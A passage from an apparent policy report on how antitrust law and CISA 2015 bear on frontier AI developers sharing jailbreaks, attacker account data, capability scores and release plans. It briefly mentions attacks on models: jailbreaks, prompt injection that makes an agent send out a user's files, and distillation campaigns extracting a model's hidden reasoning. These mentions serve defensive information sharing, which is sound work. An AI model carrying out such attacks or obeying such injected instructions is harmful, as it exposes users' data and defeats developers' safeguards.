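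Under contribution rules, a member that sends nothing could lose access while the others continue sharing. This threat is more believable than ending the exchange for everyone, but it has limits. If the others expelled one of six equal members, the highest workable cost would fall from 4 to 3.2, and the remaining five might stop sharing too. They would be even less willing to expel a leader that supplied most of their warnings, but they could pay it to share. In the unequal example with c = 1, the leader would share everything if each of the other five paid it 0.55 per period, much less than its warnings are worth to them.

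Gordon and colleagues suggest varying membership fees as one way to encourage companies to share information. They also analyze a stronger scheme in which each company pays for the other's losses from breaches, minus a fixed subsidy. This makes each company weigh the other's losses as if they were its own, but the host has to measure the losses and know how spending affects the risk of a breach, which would be very difficult for jailbreaks. Fee discounts are simpler, but members may not care much about them. In *Trust and Collaboration to Enhance Cybersecurity*, members of sharing organizations rated low fees as the least important feature. They valued having no obligation to share as highly as having a group specialized in their industry, so a strict contribution rule could drive some away.

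Legal protection lowers the part of c that comes from possible lawsuits and penalties. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes a review by seven federal inspectors general, who judged sharing under CISA 2015 adequate but found that barriers remained. CISA 2015 was in force throughout the decline of AIS, so protection alone did not keep participants contributing. Protection also does not help much if it may soon lapse, because companies then have less reason to invest in future exchanges, which lowers δ. In September 2025, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* found that the agency had not settled how it would continue AIS after the statute expired. For AI developers, part of c comes from uncertainty about antitrust law, which reportedly limited their exchange of information on distillation.

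## How antitrust law judges exchanges between rivals

Antitrust law applies to the Forum's exchange because its members compete with one another. The main US provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade, whether open or secret. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a company that sells computing capacity to one customer can't sell the same capacity to another. Courts therefore read the statute as banning only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes. People and businesses harmed by an unlawful agreement can sue for three times their losses, even when officials have no objection to the agreement.

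### Agreements, per se rules and the rule of reason

A violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. A developer that postpones a model because of worrying results in its own tests does not violate Section 1, even if a competitor independently does the same a week later. The agreement can be informal, and an understanding that each company will answer the other's questions is enough. The Forum's members signed a document, so a plaintiff could easily prove that they agreed to exchange information, and the dispute would be over how the exchange affected competition.

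Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and restrictions on output as per se illegal. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which usually has three steps. First, the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants must then show that it has benefits for competition, such as better products. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved those benefits with less harm to competition.

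Which rule applies to a promise between rivals depends on whether the promise supports a real collaboration. If two developers build a joint testing laboratory and promise not to use each other's confidential results in their own products, the restraint is ancillary to the collaboration, and a court would apply the rule of reason. If they promise not to release anything before spring and aren't collaborating on anything, the restraint is naked, and a court could condemn it per se.

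### What the courts have decided about exchanges

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the leading case on exchanging information, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that 18 cardboard box manufacturers violated antitrust law by telling one another, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. Together they had about 90% of the market in the southeastern United States. The Court reasoned that a company that learned a competitor's price usually matched it instead of undercutting it. It found a violation even though the manufacturers had not agreed to charge the same price, the exchanges were irregular, prices were falling, and the number of manufacturers in the region had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years.

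The justices disagreed about how much proof this required. Justice Fortas joined the majority but wrote that such exchanges were not illegal per se. He relied on evidence of actual effects, including unusually sharp price cuts in some periods when companies stopped exchanging prices. Three dissenters thought the government had not proved its case, partly because a new competitor could open a box factory for $50,000 to $75,000.

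In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), the Supreme Court settled that courts should judge exchanges of price information between rivals under the rule of reason. Plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to verify the prices offered to particular customers. They said they had to do this to comply with another statute, which let a seller give one customer a special discount to match a competitor's offer. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse. But it recognized that exchanging prices can sometimes make a market more competitive, and told lower courts to look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It still considered exchanges of current prices the most likely to harm competition.

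Todd v. Exxon (2001) extended this analysis to salaries. An Exxon employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of exchanging detailed pay data to hold down the salaries of managers and technical staff. She alleged that the companies had 80% to 90% of the market. A federal appeals court allowed her suit to proceed because the data was recent, included plans for future pay and was detailed enough to help the companies coordinate. The companies had also kept the data from their employees, who could have used it to negotiate. The court found her claim plausible but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

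Five factors emerge from these cases. The type of information matters most, and exchanges of prices, output and business plans are among the riskiest. Older information is less risky because a price from two years ago is a poor guide to a company's next offer. Detailed information is riskier because a company can respond to a named competitor's figure more easily than to an industry average. Concentration also adds risk because a few large companies can coordinate more easily than a hundred small ones. Courts also consider who sees the information, since customers can use published figures to find a better deal. In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a trade association to circulate information that also appeared in trade journals and went to the Department of Commerce.

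The frontier AI market is concentrated, which increases the antitrust risk of exchanging information. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and a newcomer needs billions of dollars, far more than a box factory costs. But AI models differ in ability, speed and cost and change every few months, while boxes made to the same specifications were practically identical. These differences make coordination harder, but probably not hard enough for the Forum's members to rely on them. The members have more control over the type of information they exchange than over the structure of their market.

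### Why safety is not an excuse by itself

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hurried work and endanger the public. The Court replied that defendants can't use the rule of reason to argue that competition itself is harmful. It reasoned that competition affects the safety of most products, so an exception for dangerous ones would come close to repealing the Sherman Act, and that an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

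If developers agreed to delay their models because racing one another was unsafe, they would be making the engineers' argument. They wouldn't need that argument to defend an exchange of jailbreaks, because a company that fixes a jailbreak has a better product and can still compete as hard as before. Safety counts in a company's favor when cooperation improves what customers get, but it can't justify an agreement that works by reducing competition.

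Antitrust experts still disagree about how far this reasoning goes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous answers from a panel of specialists on whether AI companies may coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation but warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." Another argued that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety benefits, and that the engineers' case arguably bars such weighing. This disagreement could decide a case about release dates, but it matters little for a warning about a jailbreak, which hardly reduces competition.

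### Seven things developers might share

The following table applies the factors to six kinds of information and one joint decision. The risk ratings are rough because no court appears to have ruled on an exchange between frontier AI developers. An API price is what customers pay to use a model through its programming interface.

| Item | How the factors apply | Antitrust risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
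| A jailbreak | Current and detailed, but technical; reveals no price or business plan | Low | Send it only to staff who build safeguards |
| An attacker's account data | Identifies a customer, but helps companies prevent fraud | Low if each recipient decides for itself what to do | Leave out what the customer pays |
| A dangerous-capability score for an unreleased model | Current, secret and specific to one company; hints at its next product | Medium | Share the test, or report only that a model crossed a threshold |
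| A release date | Reveals one company's future plans | High | Tell competitors when the public hears |
| A training-compute plan | Reveals future investment and capacity | High | Share old industry totals, if anything |
| An API price | The most sensitive type, unless the company already publishes it | Very high for future or customer-specific prices; low for published ones | Let competitors read the public price list |
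| A joint decision to cut off a named customer | An agreement about conduct, not an exchange of information | Very high | Each company decides alone, on its own evidence |

An October 2026 commentary on Mondaq makes a similar distinction. It compares sharing information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques to ordinary cybersecurity work, and describes model capabilities, release timing and training investment as closer to the limit of what competitors may discuss.

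Sharing account data carries less antitrust risk than it appears to. The data concerns individual customers, as the prices in the Container case did. But the Supreme Court's opinion in Container distinguished an earlier case in which cement manufacturers had exchanged the prices they charged specific customers. Some contractors were ordering more cement than a job needed in order to get a lower price, and the manufacturers compared records to protect themselves from this fraud. A developer that tells competitors about a customer with hundreds of false accounts is in a similar position. It would lose this justification if it also told them how much its honest customers spent.

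The capability score is the most difficult item to judge. Suppose a developer's unreleased model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer learns that its closest competitor's next model completes 20%. Models that are good at hacking are often good at programming too, so the developer may conclude that it is well ahead, delay its new model and keep charging high prices for the old one. That would hurt customers. But the competitor might learn from the 60% score that its own models would soon need a more secure test environment. A court applying the rule of reason would consider whether a less revealing warning could have given the competitor the same chance to prepare. Often it could, since the competitor might need to know only that a model had crossed a threshold.

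### Cutting off a customer together

A joint decision to cut off a customer may be a group boycott, an agreement among companies not to deal with someone. If OpenAI warns Google and Anthropic about an account, each can check its own records and decide for itself whether to keep the customer. A customer that one company wrongly bans can still buy from the others, unless all three have agreed not to serve it.

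The dissent in the Container case lists group boycotts among the practices that courts had held illegal per se, citing Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941). That case closely resembles the dispute over distillation. Dress manufacturers regarded the copying of their designs as a kind of theft and had agreed not to sell to shops that also sold the copies. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said that the boycott would have been unlawful even if every state treated the copying as a legal wrong. Companies had to take copiers to court instead of setting up a private system of punishment.

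Later decisions narrowed the rule. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member. The Supreme Court refused to condemn this per se because the expelled retailer had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something retailers needed to compete. Developers that jointly banned a customer could also argue that the customer had used false names and broken their terms. That argument would be strongest against a criminal gang and weaker against a company that trains its own models, because the ban would also hurt a competitor and a few developers acting together might well control access to the best models.

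A court might infer an agreement to ban a customer, even without a written plan, if three developers closed that customer's accounts within an hour of a shared alert and none had checked its own logs. Requiring each recipient to find its own evidence therefore protects the companies as well as innocent customers. The 1985 case also matters for rules that would expel Forum members for contributing nothing. Shutting a developer out would be harder to defend if developers could not run a safe service without the exchange.

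### Guidance from the agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law, and they sometimes publish guidance on conduct they are unlikely to challenge. Their April 10, 2014, statement on cybersecurity comes closest to covering the Forum's exchange. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement* (2014) explains that competitors may share legitimate threat information if safeguards limit the exchange of competitively sensitive facts. According to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, the agencies reasoned that such information is highly technical and very different from current or future prices and output. They also thought sharing it could lower costs and so benefit consumers.

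The 2014 statement easily covers a list of addresses that attackers use. Its reasoning probably applies to most jailbreaks too, although it was written with computer networks in mind, not models that someone can talk into misbehaving. It gives much less reassurance about sharing capability scores and none about sharing release dates. It also leaves other legal duties in place. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, points out that it does not reduce liability under privacy laws, which matters for account data. Agency guidance does not bind the courts, so a private plaintiff could still sue over an exchange that officials considered harmless. CISA 2015 went further and gave some cybersecurity sharing a statutory exemption from antitrust law.

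Companies had more guidance until 2023, when the agencies withdrew a 1996 statement on health care. The statement included a "safety zone", a set of conditions under which the agencies would normally not challenge an exchange of prices or wages. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that companies outside health care had treated these conditions as generally applicable.

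In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which contained a separate safety zone for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. They said the guidelines no longer reflected current case law and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented.

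The loss may have affected the Forum less than it affected other industries. Its six members almost certainly have well over 20% of any plausible market for frontier models, so the general safety zone would not have protected them. The 1996 conditions suited statistics about past prices and would not have suited jailbreaks, which competitors need to see immediately and in full. But the withdrawn documents also showed lawyers how officials analyzed unfamiliar arrangements, and without that explanation companies may decide not to share.

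On February 23, 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into replacing the 2000 guidelines. They took comments until April 24 and listed "information and data sharing" among the possible topics. *The Prompt* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on July 1, describes the agencies as still working on the update. Several of its antitrust experts wanted the safety zones back, and one asked for the 1996 conditions on information exchange. As of late November 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published a replacement or a draft.

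The Justice Department is separately considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, mentioned this in September. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said that none had asked for a meeting. Yet the companies have reportedly complained that unclear antitrust rules limited what they could share about distillation. They may not have asked for a meeting because they feared drawing attention to themselves. In April, Semafor asked Woodward's predecessor, Omeed Assefi, about that exchange (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). He declined to discuss it specifically but said it was "something that we monitor."

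### How EU law differs

The Forum's members also sell their models in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies. It prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that the European Commission can pursue companies for colluding through pricing software by showing a concerted practice or an exchange of information, without proving a formal agreement.

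A company can break competition law by accident more easily in the European Union than in the United States. Suppose one developer emails another its planned release date without being asked. In the United States, a plaintiff would still have to show that the two had an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a single message can be enough to break the law. The authorities may presume that a recipient that stays in the market takes the information into account, unless it clearly objects or reports the message. A developer that receives a competitor's launch plan should therefore reply in writing that it does not want such information.

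Some exchanges restrict competition "by object," so the Commission doesn't have to prove any actual effect. The 2023 guidelines put exchanges about future prices, production capacity and commercial strategy in this category, and exchanges about release dates and training-compute plans could fall into it too. Companies can still defend a restriction under Article 101(3) if they show that it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The Commission treats some environmental agreements more leniently than US officials do, according to Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), but nobody has established that AI safety would get the same treatment.

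Technical cooperation between rivals can make their products worse. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a cartel with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing it. At technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust, the three carmakers agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and assured one another that they would not compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly limit competition on safeguards if they compared them in private and settled on a common minimum.

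### The usual safeguards

Lawyers recommend several precautions for exchanges between competitors, and each works better for some kinds of information than for others.

- **Counsel present.** A lawyer approves the agenda, attends the meeting and stops any discussion of prices or launches. This suits scheduled meetings, but a jailbreak warning at midnight can't wait for one. Companies can agree in advance on a form that has fields for the prompt and the affected safeguards and none for business plans.
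- **A neutral host.** A host can remove what competitors shouldn't see before it passes a warning on, but it does not make an unlawful exchange lawful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit against casino hotels that had fed confidential prices into shared software. A Justice Department official had warned in May that "software cannot launder collusion," as Mayer Brown report.
- **Aggregation.** The host publishes only totals or averages. This is useless for a jailbreak and weak in a group of six. If the members' average training budget is $10 billion and one member plans to spend $4 billion, that member can work out that the other five average $11.2 billion.
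- **Independent decisions.** Each company decides for itself what to fix, whom to ban and when to release a model, and records its reasons at the time. Such records can help rebut a claim that companies acted alike because they had agreed to.

The Forum's list of permitted uses is a further safeguard because it leaves out pricing and product launches. It would help more in court if the Forum could show that members follow it.

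## Legal protection for sharing and the dispute over an exemption

Careful records and a strict agenda can help a company defend an antitrust suit, but the company may still spend years in court. Congress can offer more certainty by exempting some conduct from antitrust law, as it did for certain security warnings in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). The act is the strongest protection now available to AI developers that warn one another, but it covers only part of what they might share. It has lapsed twice and will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

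### What CISA 2015 protects

CISA 2015 lets a company share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with other companies or the federal government. Indicators describe an attack or a weakness, and defensive measures help stop an attack, for example by blocking certain requests. The U.S. Code allows this sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law," so a privacy statute that would normally forbid the disclosure does not apply. The company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and remove anything it knows to be personal information not directly related to the threat. For example, a warning could include an attacker's email address, but the company would have to remove the name of an innocent customer who used the same proxy service.

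Companies that follow these rules do not violate antitrust law by exchanging indicators and defensive measures, or by helping one another investigate and stop a threat. Unlike a promise from an agency, this exemption also binds private plaintiffs. It does not permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or what the U.S. Code calls "information regarding future competitive planning."

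A separate liability shield requires courts to promptly dismiss suits against private companies for sharing or receiving an indicator under the statute. The shield is not limited to antitrust claims, so it would also apply if a customer sued a developer for passing on account data. The statute also creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one, so a company's lawyers have less reason to worry about what its security team receives.

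When companies give indicators to the federal government, agencies must withhold them from people who request public records, and the companies keep any trade secret protection. Agencies may use the indicators only for listed purposes, including cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. The U.S. Code bars agencies from using the indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, but the indicators can inform new rules on the security of information systems.

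That limit could have mattered in June 2026. If Amazon had submitted its Fable 5 jailbreak under CISA 2015, Anthropic could have argued that the Commerce Department could not legally base an order on it. The department could have replied that Amazon's call to officials was an ordinary disclosure, which the statute leaves agencies free to use. A company's protection therefore depends partly on the channel the sender chooses, even when the sender is a competitor.

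CISA 2015 also leaves contracts in force. A researcher who has signed a nondisclosure agreement with one developer probably can't rely on the statute to warn another.

### Which AI warnings qualify

According to the U.S. Code (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or another attribute of a cybersecurity threat. These terms are all defined in terms of protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, which means that outsiders shouldn't be able to read the data, alter it without permission or put the system out of service. Congress wrote the definitions for attacks on computers, and they fit some AI warnings much better than others.

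Whether a jailbreak qualifies may depend on what the attacker asks the model to do. If a jailbreak makes a model write code for breaking into networks, the developer can argue that the safeguard it defeats protects information systems. Those systems belong to other people, but the definition of a security control refers to "an information system" without requiring that the developer own it. The argument is much weaker if the same jailbreak produces instructions for growing a pathogen, because that safeguard protects people rather than information systems.

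A lawyer could argue that any jailbreak damages the model's integrity because it makes the model do what its owner has forbidden. A court might accept this, but almost every misuse of a chatbot would then count as a cybersecurity threat. A cautious company sharing a universal jailbreak with competitors could demonstrate it with a hacking request and leave out the biological one. Prompt injection is an easier case because hidden instructions that make an agent send out its user's files clearly threaten the confidentiality of those files.

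The statute excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service." This exclusion probably doesn't cover an organized distillation campaign that uses thousands of false identities, because using false identities goes beyond a breach of terms, and a company that buys access in bulk may not be a consumer.

The developer still has to show a threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. This is difficult because most distillation collects answers that the model would give to any paying customer, which are hard to call confidential. The campaign that tried to extract Gemini's hidden reasoning fits the definition better, because Google was trying to keep that reasoning from users. Developers would also have to avoid exchanging customer lists. A short record of linked suspicious accounts seems safer than a file of everyone who sends many requests.

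In April 2026, companies were reportedly limiting what they shared about distillation because of antitrust uncertainty, even though CISA 2015 was in force. Their lawyers apparently did not think the statute resolved that uncertainty.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its unreleased model can guide a novice through making a virus. The result involves no attacker, no information system under threat and no flaw in a security control, so it almost certainly isn't a cyber threat indicator. It may also reveal something about the developer's next product, in which case sharing it would come close to violating the ban on sharing competitive plans.

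A score on a hacking test has the same problem, but the software flaws that a model finds during the test qualify. When OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw that its agents had exploited, it shared the kind of information that Congress intended the law to cover. Of the Forum's three categories, CISA 2015 therefore covers many threats, some vulnerabilities and very few capabilities of concern.

### Two lapses and a December deadline

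Congress originally gave CISA 2015 a ten-year term, which ended on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown began. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Of 2015 Lapses* explains that information shared before the lapse stayed protected, and that companies that kept sharing could consult the agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity.

The agreement that reopened the government revived the statute until January 30, 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days. On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to September 30, 2026, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes was retroactive to the first expiration. Companies that shared information during a lapse therefore appear to have regained their protection, but they could not have counted on this at the time. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information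 Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) says that Congress changed only the expiration date, not the definitions.

In September 2026 Congress avoided a third lapse by adding a short extension to a temporary funding bill. The protections now run until December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) attributes the repeated delays largely to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long renewal to address his concerns about free speech.

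It isn't clear how much the lapses reduced sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had little practical effect. Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), which argues for a permanent renewal, says that some companies promised to keep sharing while others would not say whether they would.

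Threat Beat provides stronger evidence from the loss of a different protection. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security closed an advisory council that had let companies and agencies discuss security weaknesses without the usual rules on open meetings and public records. Oil and gas leaders then refused to give the government a working group's findings and canceled a meeting, because they no longer knew what they could safely share. Companies may tolerate a short gap in protection if they expect Congress to close it, but they can stop discussions altogether when a protection ends without a replacement.

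The best chance of a long renewal is the annual defense bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House version would extend CISA 2015 through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep this provision. In July, the Senate had failed, by a vote of 50 to 46, to begin debate on its own version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still arguing at the start of December over what to add to the final bill, including restrictions on chip exports.

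A ten-year renewal would let developers build an exchange without worrying that its legal basis might lapse within months. Adding only a definition of AI would help them less. Legal protection for sharing a biological jailbreak would remain doubtful unless Congress also broadened the definition of a cyber threat indicator or a security control.

### Other forms of protection

Companies have several options for sharing information that CISA 2015 doesn't cover. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers already have more room to cooperate than the antitrust debate suggests, through routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. The table compares the main routes.

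| Route | What the companies get | What it leaves open | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan | Suits by private plaintiffs and states; a later change of mind | A defined exchange, such as capability warnings |
| FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of a proposed plan | The same suits; the FTC can withdraw its opinion | A similar defined exchange |
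| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason analysis and, after notice to the agencies, no triple damages | Suits for actual damages | Joint testing or research |
| New statute | An exemption for whatever conduct Congress lists | Anything outside the list | Warnings that CISA 2015 doesn't cover |

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out, and the department states whether it intends to sue. In 2000 the department used this process to tell the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge an exchange of cybersecurity information among energy companies. The Forum could submit a form for reporting that a model has crossed a danger threshold, along with rules on who may read the reports. It would have to explain the exchange in some detail, and because the department normally publishes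 its letters, the public would also learn more about how the exchange works.

FTC advisory opinions serve a similar purpose, but AI companies may hesitate to ask for one now. The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company under investigation has good reason to be careful about telling the agency how it deals with competitors.

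Neither kind of document binds a court. The October commentary on Mondaq notes that judges may find agency guidance persuasive, including in private and state cases, but that an agency can't create a statutory exemption by interpreting the law generously. A plaintiff who thinks an approved exchange raised prices can still sue for triple damages.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Courts can't treat a qualifying research venture as automatically illegal. If the companies notify both agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual losses. The act suits a joint laboratory that tests several companies' models for biological risks. It offers less help to companies that only send one another warnings, because a court might not regard that as a research venture. It also excludes exchanges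 of information about prices, costs and marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need.

A new statute could protect warnings about biology directly. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) relays a report that a defense bill included a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff for a limited antitrust exemption. The exemption would apply to sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. If the final text covered model capabilities, it would fill the largest gap in CISA 2015. It might also cover sharing about distillation if Congress treated copying a model's answers as espionage. Kitson thought AI legislation was unlikely to pass quickly.

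### The argument over an exemption

The public dispute in the autumn of 2026 was over a much larger request. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower development of advanced AI so that researchers could better understand its dangers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported him.

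In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He meant that expensive safety requirements could keep new developers out, while an exemption would let the leading companies agree on how quickly to improve their products instead of competing.

Others reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Woodward, at the Justice Department, suggested that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's job in the previous administration, said companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products. He added that legitimate security work needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work." Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, argued that the government could already use existing law against dangerous or defective products.

 

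These officials were mostly responding to the request for a joint slowdown. The Supreme Court's decision against the engineers' society suggests that only Congress could permit such a slowdown on safety grounds. The officials' objections are much weaker against an exemption for warnings, because a developer that receives a warning can still release its model whenever it likes.

Kanter is probably right that current law allows companies to exchange jailbreaks. But his assurance can't protect them from private lawsuits or settle how much they may reveal about an unreleased model. A narrow statute covering warnings about biological and other capabilities would solve both problems without allowing companies to coordinate a slowdown.

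OpenAI has played down the need for an exemption. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in Washington that collective safety mattered more than obtaining one, according to Kitson. He compared AI to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. His position is compatible with the requests Koenig describes if Lehane meant ordinary safety work and the requests concerned a slowdown. Alternatively, the companies may simply disagree.

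AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the users accuse the companies of publicly agreeing to slow development together. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement rather than merely expressed the same opinion. Neither an essay urging everyone to slow down nor a statement supporting it is a promise. Private messages in which the companies settled on release dates or limits on training would be much stronger evidence.

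The suit could affect the exchange of warnings even though it concerns something else. The plaintiffs' lawyers will probably want records of contacts among the four defendants, three of which exchange information through the Forum. If security staff discussed both jailbreaks and release schedules in the same meetings, the plaintiffs could use a legitimate exchange as evidence of an unlawful agreement.

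In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its panel's answers on coordinated rollouts. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, and one asked for prompt replies. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. That flexibility is also a drawback for a company planning a permanent exchange, since the agencies have withdrawn guidance before. One expert thought that explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating new capabilities, so the answers are only limited evidence on whether warnings need more protection.

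### Who would use the protection

Lehane said in mid-September 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been cooperating directly on safety for several weeks. CISA 2015 would protect them if they shared information about software flaws or attackers' addresses, but not if they discussed when to release their next models.

The same three companies plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), in late September they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards and certify outside auditors, Stan reports, but nobody had explained how it would enforce its rules.

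The companies took FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, as their model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and this kind of supervision can protect industry rules from antitrust law. In Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them. The AI companies had first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, so their authority would lack FINRA's legal protection.

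The authority's antitrust risk would depend on what it did. A common format for incident reports would hardly limit competition, while a rule that every developer must wait three months before releasing a model would limit it directly. Certification falls between the two, because an auditor or developer that the authority rejected could claim that its competitors had shut it out.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also limits damages against some standards organizations, but they must use open and balanced procedures, and the protection doesn't cover the companies that take part. An authority controlled by three developers might not qualify.

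The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several major technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, gives competitors another setting for contact. Baker Botts reports that the signatories promised to meet regularly and establish safety standards. Each also promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits and enforce fixes. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding."

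Each company can carry out the controls and audits on its own with little antitrust risk. The meetings need more care, and the president's support would not make an unlawful agreement legal. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend price fixing by showing that federal officials had known of their program and tacitly approved it. The signatories would be safer if they kept meetings about standards separate from the exchange of warnings, with different staff and records for each. Security engineers could then continue to share jailbreaks even if a court examined what their executives had said about slowing down.

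## What governments receive by agreement

In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so when a member sends a jailbreak through the Forum's exchange, officials learn of it only if the member tells them separately. Companies can do this voluntarily in several ways, which reach different officials and provide different kinds of information.

| Channel | What companies provide | Who sees it | What companies get back | Protection |
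|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | CAISI's testers | Test results and reports of flaws | The terms of each agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes with details of their safeguards | The institute's testers | Test results and reports of flaws | Terms agreed with each developer |
| AI playbook of January 2025 | Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems | The cybersecurity agency and its partners | Warnings and coordination | CISA 2015, where it applies |
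| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Software flaws, many of them found by AI | The agencies involved and affected vendors | Checked and ranked reports, help with patches | CISA 2015, where it applies; otherwise unclear |
| Testing framework of the 2026 executive order | Early access to the most capable models | Federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) | A decision on whether the model is covered, and some assessments | Confidentiality terms that the White House has kept private |

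### Testing agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and does not regulate AI companies. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI signed its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

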